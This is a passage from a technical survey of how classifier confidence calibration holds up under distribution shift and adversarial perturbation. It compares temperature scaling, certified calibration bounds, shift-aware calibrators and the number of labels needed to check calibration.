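| Cross-entropy and matching evidence | 54.2% | 30.6% |

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy alone had reduced clean accuracy, and matching evidence recovered about half of that drop. The model was still ten points less accurate than the original CLIP, and it did badly on pictures unlike CLIP's training data, such as the satellite images in EuroSAT, where clean accuracy fell from 43% to 19%.

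Lu and colleagues also report lower ECE under attack than earlier fine-tuning methods achieved, and higher entropy on perturbed pictures than on clean ones. However, the second loss works slightly against calibration. If it were fully minimized, average confidence would be the same on clean and perturbed pictures, but accuracy would still differ by about 24 points, so average confidence would differ from accuracy by at least 12 points on one of the two.

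### Would a temperature fitted on clean pictures help?

Very few studies seem to have directly tested whether calibrators fitted on ordinary data still work on adversarial inputs. Lu and colleagues did not compare their method with a post-hoc calibrator, and most studies that combine temperature scaling with adversarial robustness measure calibration on clean or corrupted images.

The temperatures fitted for CLIP on ImageNet usually lower confidence on every picture. When nearly all answers are wrong, this must reduce calibration error (ECE), but only to a limit, because softmax confidence can't fall below one divided by the number of classes. In the strongest test, the original CLIP got 2.5% of CIFAR-10 right. With ten classes, its confidence is at least 0.10 at any temperature, so ECE is at least 0.075. On PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes, it got about 0.1% right. Its confidence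 there is at least 0.5, so ECE is at least about 0.5. A temperature mild enough to suit clean pictures would leave ECE far above these minimums.

Temperature scaling also does nothing to make the answers more robust. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, show this for networks with a known *Lipschitz constant* L, a cap on how fast the logits can change as the picture changes. If the right class leads by a margin *M*, no change smaller than this radius can overturn the answer:

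radius = M / (√2 × L)

Dividing the logits by a temperature divides both *M* and *L* by the same number, so the radius stays the same.

Temperature scaling also doesn't necessarily make confidence harder to move. In the earlier two-class example, the top logit leads by 3 and confidence is 0.95. If the allowed changes can shift that lead by up to 1, confidence can range from 0.88 to 0.98. A temperature of 1.5 lowers the starting confidence to 0.88 and the largest shift to 0.67, so confidence can range from 0.79 to 0.94. The range grows from 0.10 to 0.14 because softmax is steeper at moderate confidences than near 1.

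Chiron and colleagues use the temperature to guide training instead. After each pass through the training data, they fit a temperature on held-out pictures and divide the network's Lipschitz limit by it. If the limit is 40 and the fitted temperature is 1.25, the next limit is 32. The limit stops changing when the fitted temperature is 1, meaning the network needs no further scaling on ordinary data. The resulting network is well calibrated on clean pictures and has a guaranteed radius within which altering a picture can't change its answer. These two properties together still don't guarantee good calibration on altered pictures.

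### Pictures that are easy to alter

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether a picture's vulnerability to attack predicts how well calibrated the model is on the *unaltered* version. They sorted clean test pictures into ten equal groups by the size of the smallest change they could find that altered the model's answer. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the model was most overconfident on the pictures that needed the smallest changes, and ECE was close to zero on the most robust ones. ImageNet showed the same general trend, except that the most vulnerable group was fairly well calibrated.

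They used this to soften the training labels by different amounts. Whenever confidence exceeded accuracy in one of the ten groups of validation images, they lowered the target probability for training images of similar vulnerability. The table compares this method with temperature scaling on CIFAR-100.

| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.061 | 0.182 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.043 | 0.140 |
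| Labels softened by vulnerability | 0.023 | 0.132 |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error by 0.018 on clean images and by 0.042 on corrupted ones, but the remaining error was more than three times as large on corrupted images as on clean ones. None of these figures come from adversarially perturbed images, although papers often cite the study when discussing attacks.

*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) uses a similar link after training. It sets each image's temperature from the gap between the top two logits, which tracks how small a change would flip the prediction. This is reasonable for ordinary images, but a perturbation also changes the gap and therefore the temperature.

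Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 adversarially trained models with ordinary versions of the same networks. When a standard attack perturbed images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ordinary models were typically more confident when wrong than when right, so using their confidence to find mistakes was worse than guessing. The adversarially trained models were less confident overall, and their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. But on a kind of perturbation not used in their training, their confidence was about as poor a guide to mistakes as that of the ordinary models.

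Adversarial training can also improve calibration under unintentional shifts. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that it lowered ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, both with and without temperature scaling. Adding temperature scaling to one type of adversarially trained network reduced its ECE from 0.105 to 0.058.

### Certified calibration

A test on perturbed images can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the result. A certificate gives an upper limit on how bad the worst case can be, which holds for every change up to a given size, including untested ones.

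Emde and colleagues build theirs on *Gaussian smoothing*. The system makes many noisy copies of a picture, runs the classifier on all of them and combines the results. Similar pictures have similar sets of noisy copies, so a small change to the picture can change the combined output only slightly. For each picture, this gives a radius within which the answer stays the same, and a lower limit *l* and upper limit *u* on the confidence. These guarantees hold with high probability, not certainty, because the number of noisy copies is finite.

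With the answers fixed, the worst possible Brier score is easy to calculate. Every right answer gets its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer its highest:

worst-case Brier = (1/n) × [Σ over right answers (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong answers u²]

The worst-case ECE is harder to find than the worst-case Brier score, because errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose eight right answers have confidence 0.9, two wrong ones have 0.7, and each confidence can move by up to 0.1. The Brier score is highest when all ten are at 0.8, but ECE is then zero because 80% of the answers are right. ECE is about 0.32 if the right answers are just above 0.8, the wrong ones are just below, and a bin boundary separates them.

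Finding the worst ECE therefore means deciding which bin each answer falls into, as well as its exact confidence. Emde and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem and solve it numerically. Their solver found errors up to about 0.2 higher than a simpler method did, but it isn't guaranteed to find the maximum. The ECE figure is therefore an estimate that could be too low, unlike the Brier limit, which is a guaranteed upper bound.

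The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model's answer is right and provably stays right. "Calibration training" is further training on pictures perturbed to harm calibration, and the table shows the better of its two versions.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, adversarial training | Worst-case ECE, calibration training | Worst-case Brier, adversarial training | Worst-case Brier, calibration training |
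|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.081 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 | 0.289 | 0.194 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 | 0.363 | 0.249 |

At a radius of 0.20, which is slightly less than one brightness step in every colour value, the estimated worst-case ECE is already about 0.27. Calibration training helped most at the larger radii, but on ImageNet it made a difference of only one or two points.

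The certificate also takes a lot of computation. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, and they certified calibration only for pictures whose answers they could certify at the same radius. Adding more noise tightens the limits at large radii but worsens scores at small ones. The certificate covers only changes of limited L2 size, and a sketch of the same object differs from the picture by far more than that.

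An engineer can still combine smoothing with an ordinary calibrator. If a smoothed confidence must lie between 0.80 and 0.95, the output of any increasing calibrator must lie between its outputs at those two values. For temperature scaling with two classes and a temperature of 1.5, these are 0.72 and 0.88. The engineer can put the new limits into the Brier formula to find how badly a calibrator fitted on clean pictures could do under attack.

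Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, avoid the noisy copies, and their method works with any trained classifier whose gradients are available. For each confidence bin, they add three terms:

limit = calibration error on clean pictures + allowance for sampling error + K × R

*K* is the highest rate at which confidence changes as a picture in that bin changes. If the clean error is 0.03, the bin holds 500 pictures, *K* is 2 and *R* is 0.1, the limit is 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.29.

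They tested this on 11 medical image tasks with an L2 radius of 0.1. On the eight tasks where the calibration and test pictures were similar, measured error stayed within the limit in 90 to 99% of bins for the two smaller vision transformers. The limits were loose, averaging 0.3 to 0.5 away from the measured error. They are also not strictly guaranteed, because *K* comes from the slope at the original picture, and the slope can be steeper nearby. The allowance for sampling error also doesn't cover answers that change under perturbation.

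The other three tasks used scans that differed between the calibration and test sets. With a ResNet-18, the share of bins within the limit fell from at least 95% to between 23% and 57%, depending on the perturbation. The first term in the limit is the error on clean calibration images, so an ordinary difference between the two sets can make the limit wrong even if no one alters an image.

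## Calibrators designed for shift and the data they need

An ordinary calibrator assumes that answers with the same score are right equally often in the source and target data. Some newer methods replace this with a weaker assumption, and others use target data to correct the calibrator. Some of these methods need only source data, some also need unlabelled target images, and others need labelled target images.

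### Without any target data

An engineer with labelled data from several sources, such as a group of hospitals, can study how the best temperature varies between them. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, use this to predict a temperature for each new image:

1. Fit a separate temperature on each source domain.
2. Take the activations from the network's second-to-last layer for every calibration image, and label each image with its domain's temperature.
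3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the activations.
4. For a new image, predict a temperature and divide the logits by it.

The method assumes that the new domain resembles one of the source domains or a mixture of them. It lowered a ResNet-50's average ECE on 14 new batches of cell-microscopy images to 0.053, compared with 0.138 for a single temperature. The gain was smaller on landmark photographs (from 0.108 to 0.098) and on corrupted ImageNet pictures (from 0.057 to 0.046). The corruption test was fairly easy, because the source data covered severities 1 and 5 and the target data the severities in between.

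The method did slightly worse than a single temperature on a minority of the new domains. A linear regression can also predict a temperature near or below zero for an image unlike any in the source data, which would make the confidence meaningless. If none of the sources contains drawings, we have little reason to trust the temperature the regression predicts for a sketch.

*Density-aware calibration* needs only one source domain. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, raise the temperature for images that lie far from the training data. For each chosen layer of the network, they measure the distance *s* from the new image's activations to those of its *k*-th nearest training image. The temperature is a weighted sum of these distances:

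T(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

They fit the weights on ordinary held-out images and don't allow negative weights on the distances, so a larger distance never lowers the temperature. With one layer, w₀ = 0.8 and w₁ = 1, an image at distance 0.4 gets a temperature of 1.2 and one at distance 0.9 gets 1.7. If there are only two classes and the top one leads by 3 logits for both images, the confidences are 0.92 and 0.85. An ordinary calibrator then processes the result.

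Tomani and colleagues combined this step with five calibrators on 12 networks. Averaged over clean and corrupted images, ECE fell in 59 of the 60 combinations. The gains varied a lot. With temperature scaling, ECE fell from 0.045 to 0.035 for a ResNet-152 but only from 0.0881 to 0.0879 for another ImageNet classifier, Xception.

The method assumes that unfamiliar images are harder, and that the relation between distance and difficulty on ordinary images also holds for more distant ones. These assumptions could fail for a clear drawing, which is unfamiliar but easy, or for a confusing photograph that looks familiar. Tomani and colleagues tested on corrupted images and on pictures from 200 classes that the classifier didn't know. Every answer for pictures in those classes is wrong, so any method that lowers confidence will look good on them. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) extends the idea to 3D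 object detection, and also lets the slope and offset of Platt scaling depend on density.

### With unlabelled target images

Unlabelled images from the target domain show what the model will face, though not how often it will be right. *Importance weighting* uses them to make the source data resemble the target data. Each source example gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

which is how much more common that kind of input is in the target data. Under covariate shift, the average loss on the target data then equals the weighted average loss on the source data:

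average target loss = average over source examples of w(x) × loss(x)

In the earlier example with a score of 0.8, easy images made up 75% of the source data and 25% of the target data. Easy images therefore get a weight of 1/3 and hard ones a weight of 3. The weighted source accuracy is 0.75 × 1/3 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.60, which equals the accuracy on the target data.

Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so engineers usually train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If this classifier trains on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability *c* of coming from the target, the weight is c / (1 − c). An input with *c* = 0.75 gets a weight of 3, and one with *c* = 0.999 gets 999.

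The method needs the source and target data to overlap. If the source data contain no sketches, no weighting can make them represent sketches. In practice, the second classifier separates sketches from photographs almost perfectly, and a few odd photographs get nearly all the weight. A low effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a sign of this problem. If one of 100 examples has a weight of 99 and the others each have a weight of 1, the set is equivalent to only about four equally weighted examples.

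In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) tested two importance-weighting methods, CPCS and TransCal, on ImageNet-Sketch. A ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.223 without calibration and 0.161 with ordinary temperature scaling. Its ECE was higher with CPCS (0.388) and TransCal (0.522).

TransCal did much better on Office-Home, which has 65 classes of objects shown as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. Its average ECE over 12 pairs of source and target styles was 0.113, compared with 0.139 for temperature scaling. The classifiers had trained on unlabelled target images with a method that makes source and target activations look alike. That training probably created the overlap that was missing on ImageNet-Sketch.

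Importance weighting also failed on text in Afrin and Shihab's audit, which based the weights on the words in each question. The method passed tests on artificial shifts for which the researchers knew the correct weights, so they attribute its failure on real tasks to describing the questions by their words. They note that such a failure doesn't prove that the relation between inputs and right answers has changed.

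Salvador and colleagues propose a simpler method that uses only the model's confidence:

1. Make five copies of the labelled calibration images, pixelated to increasing degrees, and keep the clean set as a sixth.
2. Fit a temperature on each set.
3. Measure the model's average uncalibrated confidence on the target images.
4. Use the temperature from the set with the closest average confidence.

For example, if the six sets have average confidences of 0.85, 0.78, 0.70, 0.61, 0.52 and 0.45, and the target images average 0.63, the method uses the temperature fitted on the fourth set. About 100 target images were enough to estimate the average. The researchers also tried fitting one temperature on all six sets together, which requires no target images.

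Choosing the closest set lowered ECE on sketches by a third, although pixelated photographs look nothing like sketches. The method makes the strong assumption that two datasets with the same average confidence need the same correction. On Office-Home, its average ECE was 0.143, slightly worse than no calibration (0.140). When art was the source, its results were identical to temperature scaling's, so it had almost certainly picked the clean set each time. That left an ECE of 0.281 for art to clip art, where the model was still confident and its confidence did not indicate how often it was wrong.

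### Mixing an easy and a hard calibrator

The *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble* of Zou and colleagues also uses average confidence, but blends two calibrators instead of choosing one. They fit the first on the ordinary calibration set. For the second, they keep all the images the model got wrong and only a tenth as many that it got right, which gives an accuracy of 9%. The weight on the first calibrator is

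α = average confidence on target images / average confidence on calibration images

and the calibrated logits are α times the output of the first calibrator plus 1 − α times the output of the second. Suppose the first temperature is 1.2 and the second is 3, and average confidence is 0.85 on the calibration images and 0.68 on the target images. Then α is 0.8. The logits are multiplied by 0.8/1.2 + 0.2/3 = 0.73, the same as a temperature of 1.36.

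Zou and colleagues tested the ensemble with three calibrators on six shifted sets. For a ResNet-152, the ensemble lowered ECE in 15 of 18 cases, and the three increases were all 0.002 or less. The table shows ECE without and with the ensemble.

| Test set | Temperature scaling | Splines |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (closest match to ImageNet) | 0.044 → 0.036 | 0.045 → 0.028 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.105 → 0.067 | 0.131 → 0.069 |
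| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.158 → 0.104 | 0.196 → 0.069 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.426 → 0.381 | 0.454 → 0.311 |

Fitting the splines on deliberately perturbed images, which uses no target data, did even better than the ensemble on renditions, with an ECE of 0.029. But on the easiest version of ImageNet-V2 it raised ECE from 0.013 to 0.093, because it lowered confidence just as much on easy pictures. The ensemble avoided this by adjusting to the target set.

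The ensemble works only if average confidence falls when the images get harder. It fell too little on ImageNet-A, where the remaining error is still above 0.3. Zou and colleagues warn that adversarial attacks may be another exception. If an attack raises average confidence from 0.85 to 0.93, α in the formula becomes 1.09, the weight on the cautious calibrator becomes negative, and the temperature in the example drops from 1.2 to 1.14. The method would then raise confidence on pictures that the model mostly gets wrong. Choosing the closest pixelated set has a similar weakness, since under such an attack it would pick the clean set.

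Any label-free correction inherits the errors of whatever it uses in place of labels. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for networks that classify graph nodes. Its correction is only as reliable as the label-free accuracy estimate it uses.

### Retraining the classifier

Dong and colleagues (2026) base their *expectation consistency loss* on their condition for calibration to carry over under covariate shift. The method retrains the classifier, so it isn't a post-hoc calibrator and can change the model's answers.

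An extra output layer, trained on source labels, estimates the chance that the model is right about each image. The method sorts source and target images into bins by confidence, and compares the average estimate for the two groups in each bin:

loss = Σ (share of target images in bin j) × |average source estimate − average target estimate|

Suppose 30% of the target images fall in the bin around 0.8, and the average estimates there are 0.8 for source images and 0.6 for target images. This bin adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the loss. Training reduces the loss by changing the scores so that images with different chances of being classified correctly no longer share a bin.

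Dong and colleagues prove that the number of images needed to estimate this loss grows in proportion to the number of bins and to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many images. But the proof takes the extra layer's estimates as given, and that layer was trained using only source labels. If its estimates for sketches are too high, the loss can be small while calibration is poor. A layer that gives every image the same estimate makes the loss zero, however bad the calibration.

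The method worked well on most shifts. When a DenseNet-121 was trained on photographs, art and cartoons and tested on sketches, ECE was 0.032, compared with 0.229 for temperature scaling. Accuracy changed by at most about 1.5 points in the tests on artistic styles. The method did worse on the shift from two sets of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, where ECE remained between 0.215 and 0.384.

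### Results on sketches

Yu and colleagues tested their method on corruptions, cell images and landmarks, and Tomani and colleagues tested theirs on corruptions and unknown classes. Neither group tested on stylistically different inputs, but the other methods were all tested on ImageNet-Sketch.

| Method | Target data | Network | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature for all pixelated sets | None | ResNet-50 | 0.161 | 0.159 |
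| Closest pixelated set | Unlabelled | ResNet-50 | 0.161 | 0.107 |
| Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble | Unlabelled | ResNet-152 | 0.158 | 0.104 |
| Importance weighting (TransCal) | Unlabelled | ResNet-50 | 0.161 | 0.522 |
| Expectation consistency loss | Unlabelled, with retraining | ResNet-152 | 0.628 | 0.146 |

The expectation consistency loss has by far the largest improvement, but it also started from a much larger error. Zou and colleagues report an ECE of 0.158 for a temperature-scaled ResNet-152 on the same sketches, a quarter of the figure that Dong and colleagues report, probably because the two groups trained their networks differently. After retraining, the expectation consistency loss reaches an ECE of 0.146, only slightly lower than Zou and colleagues got from ordinary temperature scaling.

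The two methods based on average confidence reached about 0.10 without retraining. Both groups used ordinary ImageNet classifiers, whose confidence does fall on sketches. These results may not carry over to CLIP or to models that generate answers.

### With some labelled target data

An engineer who has labels from the target domain can refit an ordinary calibrator on them, which gave the best average result in Afrin and Shihab's audit. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach for its estimates of the chance that a robot will complete its current task.

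Their method first scores how unfamiliar the robot's situation is. They give each moment in a set of successful demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s, and train a small network to predict the list from the activations of the model that controls the robot. If a situation occurs *n* times with different random lists, the best prediction is their average. The average squared value of its entries is about 1/*n*, or about 1 for a situation seen once and 0.01 for one seen 100 times, so the score is high in unfamiliar situations. Platt scaling, fitted on labelled successes and failures, then turns the score into a probability.

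The researchers tested this on simulated tasks and on two shifted collections, LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus, which change things such as the objects, layout, lighting, camera position and instructions. For OpenVLA-OFT, one of the two robot models, ECE during the task was only about 0.03 on both collections.

Huang and colleagues fitted a new calibrator for each shifted suite, using labelled attempts from that suite, so their result doesn't show that a calibrator fitted on the original tasks transfers. A test of transfer would keep the original slope and offset. Calibration would probably have been much worse in that test, since OpenVLA-OFT completed 78% of the original tasks but only 34% of those in LIBERO-Plus. If the score carried no information, the original calibrator would output about 0.78 every time and have an ECE of 0.44, while a refitted one would output 0.34 and have an ECE near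 zero.

The predictions made before the robot moves come close to this case. On LIBERO-Pro, their average ECE was 0.029 and their average Brier score was 0.166. Always predicting the success rate for each type of change would give a Brier score of 0.167, so the score added almost nothing at this stage. The low ECE came from refitting. During the task, the average Brier score fell to 0.045, so the score was much more informative then.

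In a separate comparison on the original tasks with the other robot model, π0.5, the researchers used 50 of every 500 attempts for calibration. VLAConf had a higher ECE than a constant prediction (0.062 versus 0.017) but also a higher AUROC (0.876 versus 0.5). VLAConf is clearly more useful for finding failures, though 0.876 may be too high. The researchers took the confidence halfway through each attempt, and for successful attempts they measured halfway relative to the moment of success, which can't be known in advance when a robot is in use.

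### How many labels a full check needs

Fitting a calibrator takes far fewer labels than checking one. Platt scaling has only two parameters, but a check has to measure accuracy separately at each confidence level. If the true accuracy at one level is *p* and the engineer labels *n* randomly chosen answers there, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when *p* is 0.5. To keep it within 5 percentage points in that case, *n* must be at least 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2, or 385 labelled answers. Doing this for each of ten confidence levels takes about 3,850 answers.

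| What the engineer wants to know | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at one level, within 5 points | 385 |
| Accuracy at ten levels, each within 5 points | 3,850 |
| The same, with 95% confidence that all ten margins hold at once | about 7,900 |
| Accuracy within 1 point at a level where about 95% of answers are right | about 1,830 |

The last row matters for the clinic that files scans scoring above 0.95. A margin of 5 points is too wide there to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 9%.

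These figures also apply only if the engineer can choose which answers to label. Confidence scores can be computed without labels, so it makes sense to score many target images first and then label 385 drawn at random from each level. If the engineer instead labels images at random, and only 5% of them fall in the rarest level, it takes about 7,700 labels to get 385 there. Labels used to fit the calibrator can't be used for the check, since the calibrator will look better on them than on new data.

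### Cheaper checks that can reveal failure

A few hundred labels are often enough to reject a bad calibrator. By labeling 385 randomly chosen target answers, an engineer can estimate overall accuracy to within 5 points and compare it with average confidence. A gap much larger than that margin shows that the calibrator has failed, but a small one is only weak evidence that it works.

Another option is to check only the answers that matter most. Suppose the clinic labels 100 randomly chosen scans that scored above 0.95. If the scores are calibrated, it should find at most five mistakes on average, and the chance of finding 12 or more is below 1 in 200. Finding 12 would therefore be strong evidence that the scores are miscalibrated, but finding five wouldn't prove they are calibrated, since the true error rate could still be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

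Formal guarantees make the check much less sensitive. For one calibrator at 95% confidence, Afrin and Shihab's test has an allowance for sampling error of about 2.4 with 16 labels in each domain, although calibration error cannot exceed 1. With 1,024 labels in each, the allowance is still 0.30. Afrin and Shihab stress that a calibrator may be bad even if the test doesn't reject it.

Checks without labels take even less work. An engineer can train a classifier to separate source images from target images, measure how far the new images lie from the training data, or compute the effective sample size for importance weighting. These checks can show that the data have changed or that a method's assumptions don't hold, but not whether the confidence is wrong, because that depends on the right answers. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026)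 reaches the same conclusion about predicting a set of likely classes instead of a single confidence: the engineer needs labelled target data unless they know what kind of shift has occurred.

Even the full check with 3,850 labels covers only the kind of data the engineer sampled. If the clinic buys a new scanner, or the proportion of difficult scans rises, accuracy at each confidence level can change again.
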